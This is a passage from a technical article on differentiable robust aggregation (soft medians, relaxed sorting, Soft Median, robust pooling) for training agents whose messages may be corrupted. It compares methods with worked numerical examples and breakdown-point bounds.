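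| τ = 0.1, gradient weights | −0.06 | 0.04 | 1.12 | −0.10 | 0.00 | |
| τ = 1, mixing weights | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.0001 | 1.06 |
| τ = 1, gradient weights | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.0007 | |

At $\tau = 1$, the soft median is close to an average of the four honest messages, because the temperature is larger than their spread and much smaller than their distance from 9.0. With independent senders and a shared encoder, the gradient variance is $\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2 = 0.29\sigma^2$, slightly below the trimmed mean's $0.33\sigma^2$ and far below the hard median's $\sigma^2$.

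The lower temperature is worse than no smoothing on this measure. Its variance is $1.27\sigma^2$, because two of the honest senders have negative gradient weights and the middle one has a weight above 1. The negative weights are correct derivatives. If the sender at 1.3 lowers its value slightly, it comes closer to the median and its mixing weight rises, which raises the output because 1.3 is above it. A sender's gradient weight turns negative when its message is more than about $\tau$ from the output. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't simply interpolate between the mean's gradient and the median's.

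### Entropic optimal transport

Cuturi, Teboul and Vert (2019), in *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport*, treat sorting as a matching problem. Each message carries a mass of $1/n$, and the method moves this mass to a set of increasing target points $y_1 < \dots < y_m$ at the lowest total cost, where cost is typically squared distance. The cheapest plan sends the smallest messages to the lowest targets, which is the same as sorting them. Adding an entropy term spreads the plan out and makes it differentiable:

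$$P_\varepsilon = \arg\min_{P}\; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}(y_j - x_i)^2 - \varepsilon H(P)$$

The rows of $P$ must sum to the masses of the messages and the columns to the masses assigned to the targets. $H$ is the entropy, and $\varepsilon$ acts as the temperature. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the problem by rescaling rows and columns in turn, which takes $O(nm\ell)$ operations for $\ell$ iterations. Cuturi and colleagues rarely needed more than 100 iterations. For a median, three targets are enough: one for the lower half, one for the upper half, and a small one between them that collects the middle value. Backpropagation can run through all the iterations. *Supervised Quantile Normalization for Low-rank Matrix Approximation* (2020) uses implicit differentiation instead.

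Before computing the costs, Cuturi and colleagues standardise the inputs and squash them into the interval from 0 to 1, so that one value of $\varepsilon$ works for inputs of any scale. This makes the soft median vulnerable to a corrupted input. As the corrupted value grows, its standardised value approaches a fixed limit, and so does the cost of moving it to the middle target. Its share of the soft median therefore does not shrink to zero. Because the method applies that share to the original, unsquashed value, a single corrupted input can move the soft median arbitrarily far.

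How much this matters depends on $\varepsilon$. With five messages, a logistic squashing function and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a very large corrupted value has a share of about 0.6%, so a value of 900 moves the output to 6.8. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one of the two values Cuturi and colleagues usually use, the share is around $10^{-22}$, which is too small to matter. However, the corrupted message still stretches the scale, so the honest messages become almost identical after standardisation and the soft median returns their average, whatever their order.

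### Projection onto the permutahedron

Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, work with the sorted vector directly. The permutahedron of $x$ is the set of all weighted averages of the reorderings of $x$. Among these points, the sorted vector has the largest inner product with $\rho = (1,2,\dots,n)$. A quadratic penalty turns this search into a projection:

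$$s_\varepsilon(x) = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \tfrac12\left\|u - \rho/\varepsilon\right\|^2$$

The algorithm computes the soft sort exactly, in $O(n\log n)$ time for the forward pass and $O(n)$ for the backward pass. It sorts the messages, then merges neighbours into blocks wherever the gap between them exceeds $1/\varepsilon$. Within a block, the soft-sorted values are spaced $1/\varepsilon$ apart around the average of the block's messages. If every gap is at most $1/\varepsilon$, nothing is merged and the result is exactly the hard sort.

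Soft sorting keeps messages that nearly agree in separate blocks, so their gradient still jumps when they swap ranks, and it merges a message far from the rest with its neighbours. A robust aggregator should do the opposite. In the running example, the largest gap is 7.7, which is below the permitted gap of 10 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the output is the hard median, 1.1. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the corrupted message merges with three honest ones and the soft median is 2.6. If the corrupted value is 900, all five messages form one block even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the soft median is the plain mean, 180.84. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, the breakdown point is $1/n$. The version with an entropy penalty is worse, since its output rises almost one for one with the corrupted value.

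### Relaxed sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. In the odd-even version, neighbours compare their values and swap if they are in the wrong order, over $n$ layers. The bitonic version needs $\tfrac12\log_2 n\,(\log_2 n+1)$ layers. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Sorting Networks for Scalable Sorting and Ranking Supervision*, replace each swap with a partial one:

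$$\text{softmin}(a,b) = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)b, \qquad \text{softmax}(a,b) = (1-\alpha)a + \alpha b, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(b-a)}}$$

The steepness $s$ is the inverse of a temperature. Petersen and colleagues report two failures. When two values are far apart, the logistic function is flat, so its gradient vanishes. When they are close together, $\alpha$ is near one half, so the swap moves both toward their average.

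When messages agree, soft sorting blurs them together, which does little harm in an aggregator. Petersen and colleagues trained networks to output which image belongs at which rank, so a half-completed swap was an error. An aggregator returns only a value, and blurring 1.0 and 1.1 moves each by at most 0.05 per comparison. Blurring also helps by dividing the gradient between the two senders. The vanishing gradient affects messages that disagree. It shuts out a corrupted sender, but also an honest sender with a rare observation.

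The remedy for both problems is to replace the difference $x = b-a$ with $x/(|x|^\lambda + 10^{-10})$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. This pushes all differences towards $-1$ or $1$. It was necessary for good accuracy beyond 21 layers, the depth of a bitonic network for 64 inputs, and it also helped shallower networks. In a robust aggregator this step is risky, because with $\lambda = 1$ every comparison mixes the same fraction of the larger value into the smaller one, however far apart they are. At $s=5$ that fraction is 0.7%, so a corrupted value of 900 adds about 6 to the smaller value in a single comparison. A small team of agents needs only a shallow network, so it can omit this step.

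Without it, a corrupted sender can do only limited damage. *Monotonic Differentiable Sorting Networks* (2022) proves that if no single swap is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, a network with $\ell$ layers is wrong by at most $\epsilon\ell$. For the logistic function, the largest error of one swap is $0.278/s$. An odd-even network for five messages has five layers, so its output stays within $1.39/s$ of the hard median, or 0.14 at $s=10$, whatever the corrupted sender transmits. The logistic version still produces negative gradient weights. The paper also uses other sigmoid functions to build networks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. These networks clearly outperformed the non-monotonic ones at sorting images of handwritten numbers, and they seem like the better choice for messages too.

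The output of a relaxed network also depends on the order in which the messages arrive, a difficulty the other methods don't have. At $s=10$, the running example gives 1.12 if the messages enter in ascending order and 1.08 if they enter in descending order. An ordinary sort before the network removes this dependence.

### Which soft medians stay robust

The table lists the results for the running example, with the corrupted value set to 9 and then to 900. The hard median is 1.1 in both cases.

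| Method | Corrupted value 9 | Corrupted value 900 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftSort, τ = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| NeuralSort, τ = 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Sorting network, s = 10, ascending input | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Optimal transport, ε = 0.1 | 1.11 | 6.80 |
| Permutahedron, ε = 1 | 2.60 | 180.84 |
| Plain mean | 2.64 | 180.84 |

In the first three methods, the weight of a distant message falls exponentially while its value grows only linearly, so a moderate value does more damage than a very large one, which has no effect. Against SoftSort at $\tau=1$, the most harmful high value is about 2.16, which raises the output to 1.16. At $\tau=10$, it is about 11.9, which raises the output to 1.91. The temperature determines how far a corrupted sender can move the output, so it should be no larger than the spread of honest messages.

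Recent work has mostly made these operators faster and easier to use. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) puts all of these families into one library and adds variants of SoftSort and NeuralSort that give distant inputs a weight of exactly zero. With such a SoftSort variant at $\tau=1$, the mixing weights in the running example are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. On one graphics card, sorting 4,096 values took 1.0 milliseconds with a relaxed network, 16 with SoftSort and 37 with NeuralSort. These differences hardly matter for a team of ten. Even with 100 inputs, Blondel and colleagues found that a simple $O(n^2)$ method trained in 16 hours, compared with 21 for their own $O(n\log n)$ method, because it used the graphics card better.

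Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, obtain soft ranks and soft selections in $O(n\log n)$ from a closed-form formula. *Fast LapSum* (2026) extends the method to millions of inputs and returns a soft mask whose entries sum to exactly $k$. This suits the trimmed mean. If $p^{(q)}$ is the soft mask for the $q$ largest messages, then

$$A_\tau(x) = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_j \left(p^{(n-k)}_j - p^{(k)}_j\right)x_j$$

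is a soft trimmed mean whose weights always sum to 1. Both masks approach 1 exponentially fast for a very large message, so their difference vanishes and the message drops out. Neither paper tests this use.

### Smooth in both passes

The simplest way to train is to use the soft aggregator in both the forward and backward passes. Two regression experiments, with no agents or messages, show the gains this can bring over a hard order statistic.

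Cuturi and colleagues trained small networks on six datasets to minimise the median prediction error in batches of 512 examples. The hard version passed the gradient only through the example with the median error, as a hard median layer does. The soft version, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, was easier to minimise and reached a lower median error on the training data in five of the six datasets, but it did worse on held-out data in five of the six. On one dataset, smoothing lowered the training error from 0.27 to 0.06 but raised the held-out error from 0.30 to 0.32.

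Blondel and colleagues fitted linear models to data with corrupted labels by dropping the largest errors. Hard trimming worked well on all their datasets. They explain that sorted values are piecewise linear and already have useful gradients, whereas ranks are piecewise constant and have none. On one dataset, when fewer than 20% of the labels were corrupted, cross-validation gave an $\varepsilon$ above 1,000, which is practically the mean. When more were corrupted, it gave an $\varepsilon$ below 0.001, which is practically the hard sort. One would expect heavier corruption to favor harder sorting, because soft sorting lets distant values affect the result.

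These results suggest trying a hard trimmed mean before a soft one. Smoothing could help a median more, because the median's gradient is much noisier, but a lower training loss would not be enough to show that smoothing helped the team.

### Hard forward, smooth backward

A straight-through estimator uses the hard aggregator in the forward pass and the gradient of the soft one in the backward pass. In code, this takes one line:

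$$A_{\text{ST}}(x) = \text{sg}(A(x)) + A_\tau(x) - \text{sg}(A_\tau(x))$$

Here sg marks a term that backpropagation treats as a constant. The receiver always gets the true median, so nothing changes at deployment, but several senders get a gradient during training. In the earlier example, where the target combined value is 2, the hard median never trains the senders at 0.8 and 1.0, whereas a straight-through SoftSort at $\tau=1$ initially raises the values of all four honest senders.

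The straight-through gradient is biased and can point the wrong way. Suppose increasing one parameter raises a sender's message by the same amount in two equally common situations. In the first, the sender is at 0.8, and raising the combined value by one unit would lower the loss by 1. In the second, the sender is the median, at 1.1, and the same rise would increase the loss by 0.3. The sender's message affects the hard median only in the second situation, so the parameter should decrease. The straight-through gradient weights the situations by 0.16 and 0.42, which gives $-0.16\times1 + 0.42\times0.3 = -0.03$, so gradient descent increases the parameter. More samples don't correct this. A lower temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisy again.

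Paulus and colleagues also point out that if a network multiplies two straight-through outputs, the product rule multiplies each soft gradient by the other function's hard value. If that value is zero, the gradient is zero. A receiver that multiplies its combined message by a gate could have this problem if both are computed this way. Applying the straight-through step once, to the whole product, avoids it.

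### Noise before a hard median

Adding random noise to the messages before an ordinary median also smooths it, on average. The idea is older than the other methods. Prillo and Eisenschlos describe SoftRank, from 2008, which averages the ranks of inputs with Gaussian noise, and Grover and colleagues add noise to scores before their soft sort to sample random orderings. For a median with independent noise $z_j$ of standard deviation $\eta$, the average gradient weight has a simple meaning:

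$$\mathbb{E}[w_j] = \Pr\left(x_j + \eta z_j \text{ has the middle rank}\right)$$

In the running example with Gaussian noise and $\eta=0.2$, numerical calculation gives weights of 0.08, 0.28, 0.42, 0.22 and almost 0, with an average output of 1.14. None of the weights can be negative. Every draw is an ordinary median, so the breakdown point is the same as the hard median's. The gradient is unbiased for the team as it runs in training, with noise included.

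A single draw still gives the whole weight to one sender, so the gradient is as noisy as before. Averaging the medians of $M$ draws reduces the variance factor from 1 to $1/M + (1-1/M)\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ are the probabilities above. With ten draws, the factor is 0.38. The extra draws repeat only the sort, not the encoders, so they add little compute. For small teams, averaging seems a better default than a straight-through median.

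### Lowering the temperature, and deploying the hard layer

Training could start at a high temperature, where the gradients are less noisy, and lower it until the layer is nearly hard. Grover and colleagues describe this trade-off between a close approximation and low variance. Learned messages complicate the schedule because the encoder can change their scale. Multiplying all messages by $\lambda$ has the same effect on SoftSort as dividing the temperature by $\lambda$, apart from the scale of the output. Blondel and colleagues note that some models can absorb the temperature this way. If the agents do better with a mean, their encoders can shrink the messages until the soft median acts as a mean, and the receiver policy can scale the result back up. A corrupted sender doesn't have to shrink its messages, so if four honest senders transmit values near zero, it can shift the output by $0.085\tau$,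 which may be many times the honest signal. Fixing the typical spread of messages with a robust measure would prevent this, but bounding the messages would not.

In some applications, a hard layer can safely replace the soft one at deployment. Blondel and colleagues train with soft ranks and test with hard ones, because their method preserves order and the task requires nothing more. *VisionSelector* (2025), which learns which parts of an image a language model should process, reports that NeuralSort and SoftSort control the number of selected parts only imprecisely, leaving a gap between training and deployment. A message aggregator is more vulnerable to such a gap, because the receiver policy has learned to react to the exact values the soft layer produces.

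With typical messages, the difference may be small, such as 1.06 instead of 1.1. It is dangerous in the earlier example of a lone warning, a 5 among eight zeros. SoftSort's median is then 0.22 at $\tau=5$, about 40% of the mean, so the team can learn to rely on the warning during training. In deployment, the hard median is 0 and the warning is lost.

Lowering the temperature gradually may not prevent this. At $\tau=1$, a warning of 5 contributes only 0.004, but the encoder can recover much of the lost influence by sending a smaller value. The best value is always about $1.04\tau$, which contributes $0.044\tau$. As the temperature falls, the encoder can shrink the warning in proportion and the receiver can amplify the result, so the team might never need to find a code that survives a hard median. No published experiment has tested whether agents do this. Using the hard aggregator in the forward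 pass at the end of training would expose the problem before deployment and give the team a chance to learn another code.

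## Distance weights and implicit gradients

Training can also avoid differentiating a sorting step. One method weights each message by its distance from the other messages, or from their median, so the gradient comes from the distances. Another defines the combined message as the solution of a minimisation problem and differentiates the condition that the solution satisfies. Both methods come from networks for graphs, images and point clouds.

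### Soft Medoid and Soft Median

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, wanted to protect graph networks from attackers who add false links. Each false link puts one more vector into a node's average, much as a corrupted sender does to a receiver's. Their starting point was the medoid, the member of a set with the smallest total distance to all the others. The Soft Medoid replaces this choice of one member with a weighted mean:

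$$A(x)=\sum_j s_j x_j, \qquad s_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \|x_i-x_j\|\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \|x_i-x_q\|\right)}$$

Here $x_j$ is the whole message of sender $j$, and $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the result approaches the medoid, and as $T$ becomes very large, it approaches the plain mean.

The Soft Median, from Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, measures distance from the coordinate-wise median $\bar x$ instead. With $d$ numbers per message,

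$$s_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_j-\bar x\|/(T\sqrt d)\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\|x_q-\bar x\|/(T\sqrt d)\right)}$$

The Soft Median approaches the mean at high temperature. At low temperature it approaches the message closest to the coordinate-wise median, which may differ from the median itself. If three senders transmit (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0), which nobody sent. All three messages are equally far from it, so the Soft Median is (⅓,⅓,⅓) at any temperature above zero.

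For an odd number of scalar messages, the Soft Medoid is the middle row of NeuralSort and the Soft Median is the middle row of SoftSort. With vector messages, a soft sort gives a sender a separate weight in each coordinate, but the Soft Medoid and Soft Median give the whole message one weight, so a sender that is unusual in one coordinate loses influence in all of them.

The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of messages, so its computation grows with the square of the message count. On a small citation graph, one training epoch took 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 5.1 for an ordinary graph network. The Soft Median's computation grows only linearly. For a receiver with nine incoming messages, there are only 36 pairs, and either method is fast.

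In 2020, Geisler and colleagues also tried a coordinate-wise median based on Cuturi and colleagues' optimal-transport sorting method. They rejected it because it took too much computation for repeated message passing. A graph network aggregates at every node in every layer, and each aggregation would require solving a transport problem for every coordinate. This objection hardly applies to a small team of agents, or to SoftSort, which the Soft Median closely resembles.

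### Why the breakdown point stays at one half

Every message has a positive weight at any temperature above zero, but a corrupted message can't move the output without limit because, as in SoftSort, its weight falls faster than its value grows.

Suppose $h$ honest senders all transmit 0 and $f$ corrupted senders all transmit $p$. Under the Soft Medoid, a corrupted message has a total distance of $hp$ to the others, and an honest one has $fp$. The ratio of their weights is therefore

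$$\frac{s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{honest}}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(h-f)\,p}{T}\right)$$

The corrupted senders' contribution is proportional to $p$ times this ratio. If $h > f$, the product goes to zero as $p$ grows, for any finite $T$. If $h = f$, the ratio is 1 and the output is $p/2$, which grows without bound. The breakdown point is therefore the same as the hard median's. The attacker does best here by putting all the corrupted messages at one point, because corrupted messages that are far apart add to each other's total distance.

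The argument for the Soft Median relies on the coordinate-wise median staying within the range of honest values as long as honest senders are the majority. Honest messages therefore stay within a fixed distance of the median, while a corrupted message's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the median. With four honest senders at 0, one corrupted scalar message and $T=1$, a corrupted value of 1 moves the output by 0.084, a value of 5 by 0.008, and a value of 20 by about $10^{-8}$.

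The exponential is more than the proof needs. Any weight that falls faster than one over the distance would keep the contribution bounded.

### Bounded error is not small error

"Any finite temperature" includes very high ones. In the setting above with scalar messages, the most that $f$ corrupted senders can move the Soft Median is $uT$, where $u$ solves

$$u\,e^{u} = \frac{f}{e\,h}$$

With one corrupted sender in five, this is $0.085T$, the same as for SoftSort, and with two it is $0.20T$. At $T=1000$ the breakdown point is still one half, but one corrupted sender can move the output by about 85 when every honest sender sends 0.

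Geisler and colleagues derive a worst-case error bound for the Soft Medoid of $n+1$ times the size of the largest honest message, after centring, and call it loose. The bound can't hold for all attacks. If every honest message is 0, it allows no error, but a corrupted message at a moderate distance still has an effect. Their proof takes the limit of infinitely distant corrupted messages. In their simulation with 50 points in two dimensions, a high temperature gave a smaller error than the hard medoid when the corrupted points were at a distance of 1,000, because it averaged the clean points. At a distance of 10, a high temperature gave a larger error once there were many corrupted points.

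Even a hard median allows large errors if honest messages disagree. Suppose three honest senders transmit 0, 5 and 10, and two other senders are corrupted. The corrupted senders can put the median anywhere from 0 to 10. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, 2026) points out that the breakdown point only indicates whether arbitrary manipulation is possible. It does not measure bounded manipulation, and a minority can still move a geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the inputs) by a significant amount.

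For aggregators that minimise a sum of distances, the triangle inequality shows what the error depends on. Let $\Omega$ be the total distance from the honest messages to their own median. Then $f$ corrupted senders can move the result by at most

$$\frac{2\Omega}{h-f}$$

The bound grows as honest senders disagree more, which raises $\Omega$, and as the corrupted senders approach half of the total. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) gives a weighted example with rankings, in which the honest weights sum to 5 and $\Omega = 5$. An outlier of weight $w$ can then move the median by at most $10/(5-w)$, which is 2.5 at $w=1$ and 10 at $w=4$. The weighted case matters for teams that combine a robust aggregator with attention, because a single corrupted sender that receives more than half of the attention can break a weighted median.

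Geisler and colleagues let an attacker change a quarter of the edges in a graph network and measured how far the aggregated vectors moved. This error was only about 20% lower with the Soft Median at $T=0.2$ than with an ordinary weighted sum. They warn that an optimal breakdown point doesn't prove robustness to an adversary.

### When a gradient weight turns negative

As with SoftSort, a low temperature can make some of the Soft Median's gradient weights negative. For scalar messages, with the hard median $\bar x$ treated as a constant, differentiating the softmax gives

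$$w_j = s_j\left[1-\frac{\operatorname{sign}(x_j-\bar x)\,(x_j-A)}{T}\right]$$

For a sender that lies beyond both the median and the output $A$, this is $s_j(1-|x_j-A|/T)$, so the sign changes at a distance of $T$ from the output. The running example shows weights of both signs:

| Soft Median | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 9.0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5, mixing weights | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 1.06 |
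| T = 0.5, gradient weights | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 | |
| T = 0.1, gradient weights | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 1.08 |

When the median is treated as a constant, the gradient weights add up to 0.77 at $T=0.5$ and 0.52 at $T=0.1$. They fall short of 1 because they omit the effect of moving the median, which only the middle sender can do. Full backpropagation adds this effect to the middle sender's weight, raising it to 0.56 at $T=0.5$ and 1.12 at $T=0.1$. Treating the median as a constant spreads the gradient more evenly across senders, but for any parameter that shifts all messages together, it loses about a quarter of the gradient at $T=0.5$ and about half at $T=0.1$.

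When a message has a negative weight, gradient descent moves it in the opposite direction to the change needed in the combined value. Suppose $T=0.1$, the senders have separate parameters, and the receiver's loss would fall if the combined value rose. Gradient descent then lowers the message at 1.3, and moving it to 1.2 raises the combined value from 1.084 to 1.092. The message keeps moving inwards until it is about $T$ from the combined value, where its weight is zero.

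If lowering the combined value would reduce the loss, gradient descent raises the message instead of lowering it, which pushes the sender out of the average. The negative weight is largest at a distance of about $2T$ and shrinks beyond that, so a sender that moves far enough out gets almost no gradient and may stay there. With noisy rewards, a few misleading episodes could cause this.

An encoder's message for a rare observation will often be far from the median. When the receiver needs that message to raise the combined value, the encoder learns to make it less distinctive. How distinctive it can remain depends on the temperature. A temperature at or above the spread of honest messages avoids most of this, but limiting the damage from a corrupted sender requires a temperature no larger than that spread, which leaves a narrow range. Geisler and colleagues found a similar optimum for the Soft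 Medoid in graph networks. Robustness improved as they lowered the temperature to about 0.2 and worsened below that, which they suspect was because the layer was ignoring all but one input.

Longer messages suffer less. For vectors, the derivative is a matrix:

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_j} = s_j\left[I-\frac{(x_j-A)(x_j-\bar x)^\top}{T\sqrt d\;\|x_j-\bar x\|}\right]$$

If $A$ is close to $\bar x$, a step directly away from the median has weight $s_j(1-\|x_j-\bar x\|/(T\sqrt d))$, which can be negative. A small sideways step, which keeps the distance to the median the same, has the full weight $s_j$. A message of 16 numbers has 15 sideways directions, so an outlying sender can still learn to change most of the message's content.

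The drawback of the factor $\sqrt d$ is that a corrupted sender can put its whole deviation into one coordinate, where the effective temperature is then $T\sqrt d$, or $4T$ for 16 numbers. An honest sender can do the same. At $T=1$, a lone warning of 5 among eight zeros contributes 0.17 to its coordinate if the message has 16 numbers and the senders agree on the other 15, compared with 0.004 if the message is a single number.

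### Pooling as a minimisation problem

The robust pooling layers of Gould and colleagues define the output by what it minimises. For one coordinate,

$$A(x) = \arg\min_u \sum_j \phi(u-x_j;\,\alpha)$$

The function $\phi$ penalizes distance from a message, and $\alpha$ sets the distance at which a message starts to count as an outlier. A quadratic penalty gives the mean, and an absolute-value penalty gives the median.

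Most other penalties have no closed-form solution, so the forward pass uses a numerical solver. The backward pass doesn't need the solver's steps. At the minimum, the derivative of the total penalty is zero, and it must remain zero when a message changes slightly and the output adjusts. Differentiating this condition with respect to $x_j$ gives the gradient weight:

$$\sum_i \phi'(A-x_i) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_j = \frac{\phi''(A-x_j)}{\sum_i \phi''(A-x_i)}$$

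This is implicit differentiation. The weights always add up to 1, and each sender's share depends on the curvature of the penalty at its distance from the output. The formula doesn't work for the hard median, because an absolute value has no curvature except at its kink, and the fraction becomes zero over zero. The robust penalties are therefore curved near zero. With $z$ as the distance from the output, and leaving out constant factors, their curvatures are

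$$\phi''_{\text{pseudo-Huber}} = \left(1+\frac{z^2}{\alpha^2}\right)^{-3/2}, \qquad \phi''_{\text{Welsch}} = \left(1-\frac{z^2}{\alpha^2}\right)e^{-z^2/2\alpha^2}, \qquad \phi''_{\text{truncated}} = \begin{cases}1 & |z|\le\alpha\\ 0 & |z|>\alpha\end{cases}$$

The truncated quadratic is an ordinary quadratic up to $\alpha$ and constant beyond it. The Huber penalty has the same curvature but continues as a straight line. In the running example:

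| Penalty | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 9.0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated quadratic, α = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Huber, α = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Pseudo-Huber, α = 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.0006 | 1.32 |
| Pseudo-Huber, α = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| Welsch, α = 1 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.05 |
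| Welsch, α = 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 1.05 |

The truncated quadratic weights inliers and outliers as a trimmed mean does, but it chooses the inliers by distance rather than rank. It keeps the honest sender at 0.8, which a trimmed mean with $k=1$ drops, and it can reject more than $k$ outliers. If two of the five senders transmit 900, the trimmed mean is 300.70, while the truncated quadratic returns 0.97, the average of the three honest messages.

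However, the threshold has to suit the scale of the messages, which the encoder can change during training. The output can also jump, whereas a trimmed mean has jumps only in its gradient. If the sender at 1.3 gradually raises its value, then at about 2.12 leaving it out gives a lower objective value than keeping it in, and the output drops from 1.26 to 0.97. The computed gradient does not include this drop, so averaging it over more episodes does not give the gradient of the average loss.

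The Huber and truncated quadratic rows have identical gradient weights but different outputs. Under the Huber penalty, an outlier pulls on the output with the same force at any distance, so it receives no gradient even though it moves the output by 0.25.

### Pseudo-Huber or Welsch

The pseudo-Huber penalty is a smooth version of the Huber penalty. Its curvature is positive everywhere, so no sender gets a negative weight. For distant messages, the weight falls as the inverse cube of distance, much more slowly than an exponential, so a sender far from the rest still gets a weak gradient in the right direction. The drawback is that outliers exert a constant pull, which moves the output to 1.32 at $\alpha=1$. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the pull.

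The Welsch penalty levels off at large distances, so a distant message has almost no effect on the output, which is 1.05. But the penalty's curvature is negative beyond $\alpha$, so at $\alpha=0.2$ the honest senders at 0.8 and 1.3 have negative weights. This affects their encoders in the same way as under the Soft Median.

No smooth penalty avoids this trade-off. For a distant message to lose its influence, the slope $\phi'$ must rise from zero and later return to zero, and the curvature $\phi''$ is negative while the slope falls. The trade-off also applies to the truncated quadratic, whose slope drops from $\alpha$ to zero at a single point. Backpropagation does not account for this drop, which is also what makes the output jump.

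Pseudo-Huber with a small $\alpha$ looks like the better choice for training message encoders. At $\alpha=0.1$ the output is 1.12, close to the hard median of 1.1, and all weights are positive. With independent senders and a shared encoder, its gradient variance is $0.54\sigma^2$, compared with $1.27\sigma^2$ for the fully differentiated Soft Median at $T=0.1$. Nobody has compared the two on learned messages. Gould and colleagues tested their layers on point clouds, where robust pooling handled outliers better than max or average pooling.

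*Exploiting Problem Structure in Deep Declarative Networks* (Gould, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) applies the penalty to the distance between whole vectors, $\|u-x_j\|$. Outward and sideways steps then have different weights, as they do under the Soft Median. Up to a matrix shared by all senders, a message at distance $z$ has weight $\phi''(z)$ for an outward step and $\phi'(z)/z$ for a sideways step. At a distance of $5\alpha$, the pseudo-Huber weights are 0.0075 outwards and 0.20 sideways. The plain Huber penalty gives a scalar outlier no gradient, but it does give an outlying vector a gradient in the sideways directions.

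Their method computes this gradient by first multiplying the receiver's gradient by the inverse of the shared matrix. It then needs only one vector per sender, whereas the obvious approach stores a $d\times d$ matrix for each. For nine messages of 16 numbers, this reduces storage from 2,304 values to 144.

### When the minimum is not unique

A convex penalty can have an interval of solutions. If four senders transmit 0, 0, 10 and 10, the Huber penalty with $\alpha=1$ is minimized at every value from 1 to 9, because the slopes from the two pairs cancel. All the curvatures inside the interval are zero, so the gradient formula fails. Gould and colleagues suggest adding a small quadratic term or using a pseudo-inverse. Both make the formula computable, but in this example they give every sender a weight of zero. The pseudo-Huber penalty has a single minimum at 5 and gives each sender a quarter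 of the gradient.

Penalties that level off can have several separate minima. Suppose five senders transmit 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The truncated quadratic with $\alpha=1$ has two equally good minima, at 0 and 10, while the median is 5. The output becomes 0 if the two senders at 10 send slightly different values, and 10 if the two at 0 do. The pair that sets the output also receives the whole gradient. Agents that observe different things could easily produce messages like these.

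The implicit gradient is valid at any isolated minimum with positive total curvature, but it describes only small movements of that minimum, not a switch to another. Near the point where a minimum disappears, the total curvature approaches zero and the gradient weights can become very large. The result also depends on where the solver starts. For the Welsch and truncated penalties, Gould and colleagues start once from the mean and once from the median and keep the better result. With a corrupted value of 900 in the running example, the mean is 180.84, where the penalty is flat and a gradient-based solver cannot move. The solver finds the honest messages only when it starts from the median, so the layer still depends on a hard median in the forward pass.

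Bonnet-Weill and colleagues make the minimum unique by pulling a geometric median towards a fixed anchor $x_0$:

$$A(x) = \arg\min_u\; \frac{1}{L}\|u-x_0\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j\|u-x_j\|$$

Each sender pulls on the output with a force of at most $\lambda_j$ against the quadratic term, so replacing one message can move the output by at most $L\lambda_j$, however much the honest messages disagree. This is a stronger guarantee than a breakdown point, but the output may differ from the messages even when they all agree. With scalar messages, an anchor at 0, $L=1$ and all $\lambda_j=1$, five senders that all transmit 5 produce an output of 2.5. Their gradient weights are also zero, because the force from each sender doesn't depend on how far its message lies above the output. Raising $L$ to 2 brings the output to 5, but one sender can then move it by up to 2.

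## Which message codes can pass through a median

Repeated information survives a median, but information that only one sender has can also pass through, and then the team gets almost no protection. Training encoders through a median therefore may not produce the redundancy that would make the team robust. The argument for this is based on small constructed examples, not on messages from trained teams.

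### Three codes for five senders

Suppose five senders hold the private numbers 0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and −0.5, all between −1 and 1, and each message has five coordinates.

In a slot code, each sender writes its number in its own coordinate and zeros in the other four. The mean preserves all five numbers. A 0.6 in coordinate 1 becomes 0.6/5 = 0.12, which the receiver policy can multiply by five to recover the original. The median and the trimmed mean with $k=1$ return 0 in every coordinate, as they did for the lone warning among zeros.

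In a repetition code, all five senders report one quantity that they can all observe, such as the distance to the same wall. If the four honest readings are 0.28, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.33, the median stays between 0.30 and 0.31 whatever a corrupted fifth sender reports. This redundancy is desirable, but the code transmits only one number, and every sender must know it.

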